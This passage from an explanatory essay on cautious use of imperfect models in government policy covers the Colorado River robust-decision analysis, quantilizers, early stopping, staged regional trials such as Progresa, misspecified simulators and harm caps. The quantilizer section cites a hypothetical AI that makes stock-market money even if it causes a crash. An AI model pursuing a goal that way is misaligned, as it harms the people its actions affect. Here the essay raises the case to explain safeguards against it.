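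Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes the analysis. The bureau, which runs the river's large federal dams, worked as follows:

1. It combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, making 1,200 futures that run from 2027 to 2060.
2. It simulated each plan in every future.
3. It set goals, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Ten feet below that, the lake reaches the minimum level for generating power.
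4. It ranked the plans by the share of futures in which they met each goal.
5. An algorithm then looked for the river conditions that best separated success from failure.

The last step produced the most useful kind of result, a threshold to compare with the historical record. Under the Supply Driven plan, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if river flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year during a ten-year drought. Flow in the worst decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Officials can act on that comparison without agreeing on how likely another such drought is.

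The rankings depend more on the choice of futures. If one plan succeeds in every wet future and no dry one, while another succeeds in 60% of each kind, the first ranks higher when 70% of the simulated futures are wet and the second ranks higher when only 40% are. The bureau designed its futures to cover a wide range without gaps, which makes it less likely that one kind is overrepresented by accident but still gives each kind some weight. All 1,200 futures also use the same reservoir model, so an error in its rules for moving water would affect every one.

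The bureau ran more than 100 analyses covering 17 resources, from fish to electricity, and held three to six meetings with experts on each. It also put a simplified version of the analysis online. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 plans of their own. The tool helped shape two of the official alternatives.

Simulation did not bring the states to agreement over the Colorado River. After years of stalled talks, the federal government released its final environmental study in July (Cohen 2026, *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*) and adopted a plan in August without a deal among the states (Winslow 2026, *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*). Snider (2026) warned that the cuts Arizona faces could lead to a legal fight (*Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*).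 A simulation can show how often a reservoir stays high enough, but not how much water Arizona should give up to keep it there.

The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) describes a ten-year framework that permits a broad range of operations and sets detailed guidelines for only the first two years, which leaves room to adjust. Those years have not started, so there is no evidence yet on whether the method led to a better plan.

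### Picking at random among good policies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market that does so regardless of whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor proposed a limit for AI systems called a quantilizer, which ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top share q, such as the top 1%.

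The options come from a base distribution, for instance the policies that officials normally consider. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to choose any option as a plain random draw would be. Therefore

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × average harm of a random draw

This holds even if the model gives its highest scores to the most harmful options. For the earlier model that overrates the one policy in 10,000 that would cause a banking crisis, a quantilizer gives these results:

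| Share to pick from | Chance of a crisis | Average true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 0.39 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 0.56 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 0.38 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | −3.0 |

The top 1% works best of these, but only because policies that cause a crisis are as rare as one in 10,000, a figure nobody would know in practice. Even at that rate, a government that used the 1% rule for 50 separate decisions would have about a 40% chance of at least one crisis.

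The base distribution has to be fairly safe. Laws that other countries have passed might be safe enough, but randomly generated tax codes would not be. A search limited to past policies also can't find new ones, which in the straight-line example would keep x at or below 0.4.

Ministers are unlikely to choose a tax at random. They might prefer to receive the top 1% as a shortlist and decide for themselves, but the bound would then no longer apply, because it depends on the random draw. If they chose the highest-scoring option on the list, that would be full optimization.

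### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues, whose experiments showed true rewards rising and then falling, also derived a rule for when to stop. It needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the direction in which the model's score rises fastest and the direction in which true welfare does. The search stops when

score gained per unit of distance < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

In the earlier example of vaccination and screening, the score 2x + y rises at its maximum rate of √5, or about 2.24, per unit of distance while both programmes grow. The angle between the score and true welfare, 2x − y, is about 53 degrees, which gives a stopping threshold of 1.79. Once the vaccine runs out, only screening can grow, and the score rises by just 1 per unit of distance. This is below the threshold, so the search stops with true welfare at 3 instead of continuing until it falls back to 0.

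An official who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees would set the threshold at 0.77 and lose the whole gain. Too much caution can also reduce welfare. If true welfare were 2x + ½y, so that screening did some good, stopping at the same point would give 4.5 instead of 6.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents any fall in the true reward if θ is large enough, and it prevented any such fall in all their experiments. It also gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of the environment. The rule stops as soon as any true reward allowed by θ might fall, even if most of them would still rise.

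They suggest estimating θ by having experts judge some outcomes directly. They also propose using the stopping point as a cue to get more information about the true reward, after which the system could continue. For economic policy, much of that information would have to come from trying the policy.

### Trying a policy in some regions first

A staged trial would work like this:

1. The model proposes a policy, and officials publish its predicted effect.
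2. They choose at random which regions adopt it first.
3. After a fixed period, they compare those regions with the rest.
4. If the difference is close to the prediction, they extend the policy. If not, they revise or drop it and refit the model.

Say the model predicts that a wage subsidy will raise employment by 3 points. A measured rise of 2.5 points, give or take 1, would justify extending the subsidy, but a rise of 0.5 with the same margin would not. With a margin of 4 points, officials could conclude little from either result. Choosing the first regions at random separates the policy's effect from other shocks more simply than the tariff test by Adão and colleagues can. However, the other regions have to wait for the policy if it works, and the trial regions are harmed if it doesn't. If officials try ten policies and pick the one with the best result, they also face the optimizer's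 curse again, so they need to run a second trial of that policy before extending it.

In the late 1990s, Mexico's Progresa program began paying poor families in randomly chosen villages if their children attended school. The comparison villages joined later. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions using only data from before the payments began, and reported in 2006 that its predictions tracked the measured effects. They then used the model to find a payment schedule that it predicted would raise schooling more at a similar cost. The trial is good evidence that the model is accurate for payments close to those Mexico tried, but the new schedule would need its own trial.

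### When a wrong simulator still helps

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) examines when such trials are worth running if a simulator was accurate when built but has since become outdated. For example, if a shop sells out every day, its records show how many items customers bought but not how many more they would have bought. The records may therefore never show that a larger order has become better.

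Refitting the simulator to those records may not help. If the untried option improves by £1 a day relative to the current one, the shop loses £55 in the first ten days after the untried option becomes better and £210 in the first twenty. Parikh and colleagues prove that such losses can grow with the square of time, however often the operator refits. They also prove that the operator can detect such a change only by trying other options, which causes losses if nothing has changed.

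One way to limit losses from policy trials is to set a budget for them. Before each trial, the simulator estimates how much the trial will lose if the current policy is still best, and the operator runs only trials that fit within the budget. The expected real loss can exceed the budget only by an amount that depends on the simulator's errors. A smaller budget reduces the potential loss but also makes the operator less likely to notice a change.

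They tested the idea on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days:

- When stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the old simulator's policy by more than about 3%.
- When mistakes were expensive but demand had changed at few machines, refitting to ordinary sales data usually worked best.
- When mistakes were expensive and demand had risen unnoticed at many machines, the trials raised profits by a median of 72%, compared with 51% for refitting alone.
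- When nothing had changed and mistakes were expensive, the trials usually cost about 2%. Two methods that experimented on all machines without a budget lost 16% to 30% and 87% to 96%.

The simulator helped in deciding whether to run a trial and estimating what it might cost, but not in choosing which trial to run, since picking at random from the same list did about as well. That is encouraging for a government with a poor model, because estimating the cost of a small trial is easier than finding the best national policy. But the simulator in this study was exactly right about the past, and only the mix of customers had changed. A model that left out banks would have a more serious flaw, and could also get the cost of a trial wrong.

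### Policies that cannot be tried on a small scale

Parikh and colleagues assume that what happens at one machine does not affect the others, but regions often do affect one another. Suppose a subsidy adds 2,000 jobs to a trial region, but 1,500 of them moved from the comparison region. Comparing the changes in the two regions would give an estimated effect of 3,500 jobs, although the country gained only 500.

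Other policies have no regional version. A country has one exchange rate and usually one central bank interest rate, and it can't leave a currency union one province at a time. If tariffs varied by region, importers would ship goods through the port with the lowest tariff. A country can cut emissions in one region to learn what that costs, but the effect on the climate depends on total global emissions.

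Trials can also be too short. A rule meant to prevent banking crises might need decades of testing. If crises strike in 2% of years, a five-year trial has about a 90% chance of seeing none, whether or not the rule works. People may also treat a trial as temporary, so a short trial of an investment subsidy can exaggerate the subsidy's permanent effect, as Lucas's work on tax credits implies.

These are often the decisions governments most want a model for. Officials can still test parts of the model, such as how households respond to higher fuel prices, but they can't test how the parts combine across a whole economy.

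### Proofs, simulations and government use

The evidence for each limit is of a different kind:

| Limit | What researchers have proved | What simulations or fitted models show | Use in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dose | Smallest expected squared miss, if the doubt about the effect is known | Some kinds of doubt call for a larger dose | A rule of thumb in central banks |
| Smaller set of policies | Loss of at most twice the model's largest error in the set | A penalty kept Craine and colleagues' plan away from extreme settings | Common where officials compare a few drafted options |
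| Worst case | A floor under welfare, if the true model is in the set | Can call for stronger action in monetary models | No well-known case of a government adopting the policy it picks |
| Robust decision making | No guarantee about real outcomes | Identified droughts that would defeat particular river plans | Colorado River, with results still to come |
| Quantilizer | A ceiling on expected harm relative to ordinary policies | Helps in simple examples if the share is well chosen | None known |
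| Early stopping | No fall in true reward, if the angle is within the assumed limit | Prevented every fall, at a cost of 10% to 44% of reward | None known |
| Staged trial | A ceiling on expected trial losses, plus a term for model error | Large gains when changes were hidden, widespread and expensive to miss | Progresa in Mexico |

The proofs are sound, but nearly all depend on an assumption that a government would struggle to check. Staged trials have the best practical record because they measure the model's error, at least for the policy tried. Of the other limits, restricting the search to familiar policies is the easiest for officials to apply, because they can see whether a policy resembles earlier ones more easily than they can estimate an angle or the frequency of disasters.

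### Limits do not choose the goal

None of these limits determines which welfare function to optimize. Chen and You fitted their model to Hungarian classrooms and searched for seating plans with two different goals. Compared with random seating, the model predicted that the plan maximizing friendships would reduce weaker pupils' access to high-achieving friends, while the plan maximizing this access would increase both access and friendships. A school that tested either plan cautiously would still have to decide which goal it preferred.

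A limit can itself contain a value judgement. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) proposes capping the share of people that a policy harms. In its example, a programme helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Average welfare rises, so maximizing it would mean adopting the programme for everyone, but a 5% cap would rule that out.

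Nobody can observe directly who was harmed, because each person either joins the programme or does not. If 60% of participants find work, compared with 50% of a randomly chosen comparison group, the share who would have found work only without the programme could be anything from 0% to 40%. Jin and Egami's method allows for the worst of these possibilities. For randomized experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, they prove that it keeps the expected share harmed below the cap. But it also excludes some people whom the programme would have helped. Whether 5% is the right cap, or whether a large gain for most people can justify more harm to a few, is a moral question.

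Officials could handle the dispute over discounting in DICE by putting Nordhaus's and Stern's discount rates into a worst-case search as if they were two rival models, but neither rate is a prediction that could turn out to be correct.
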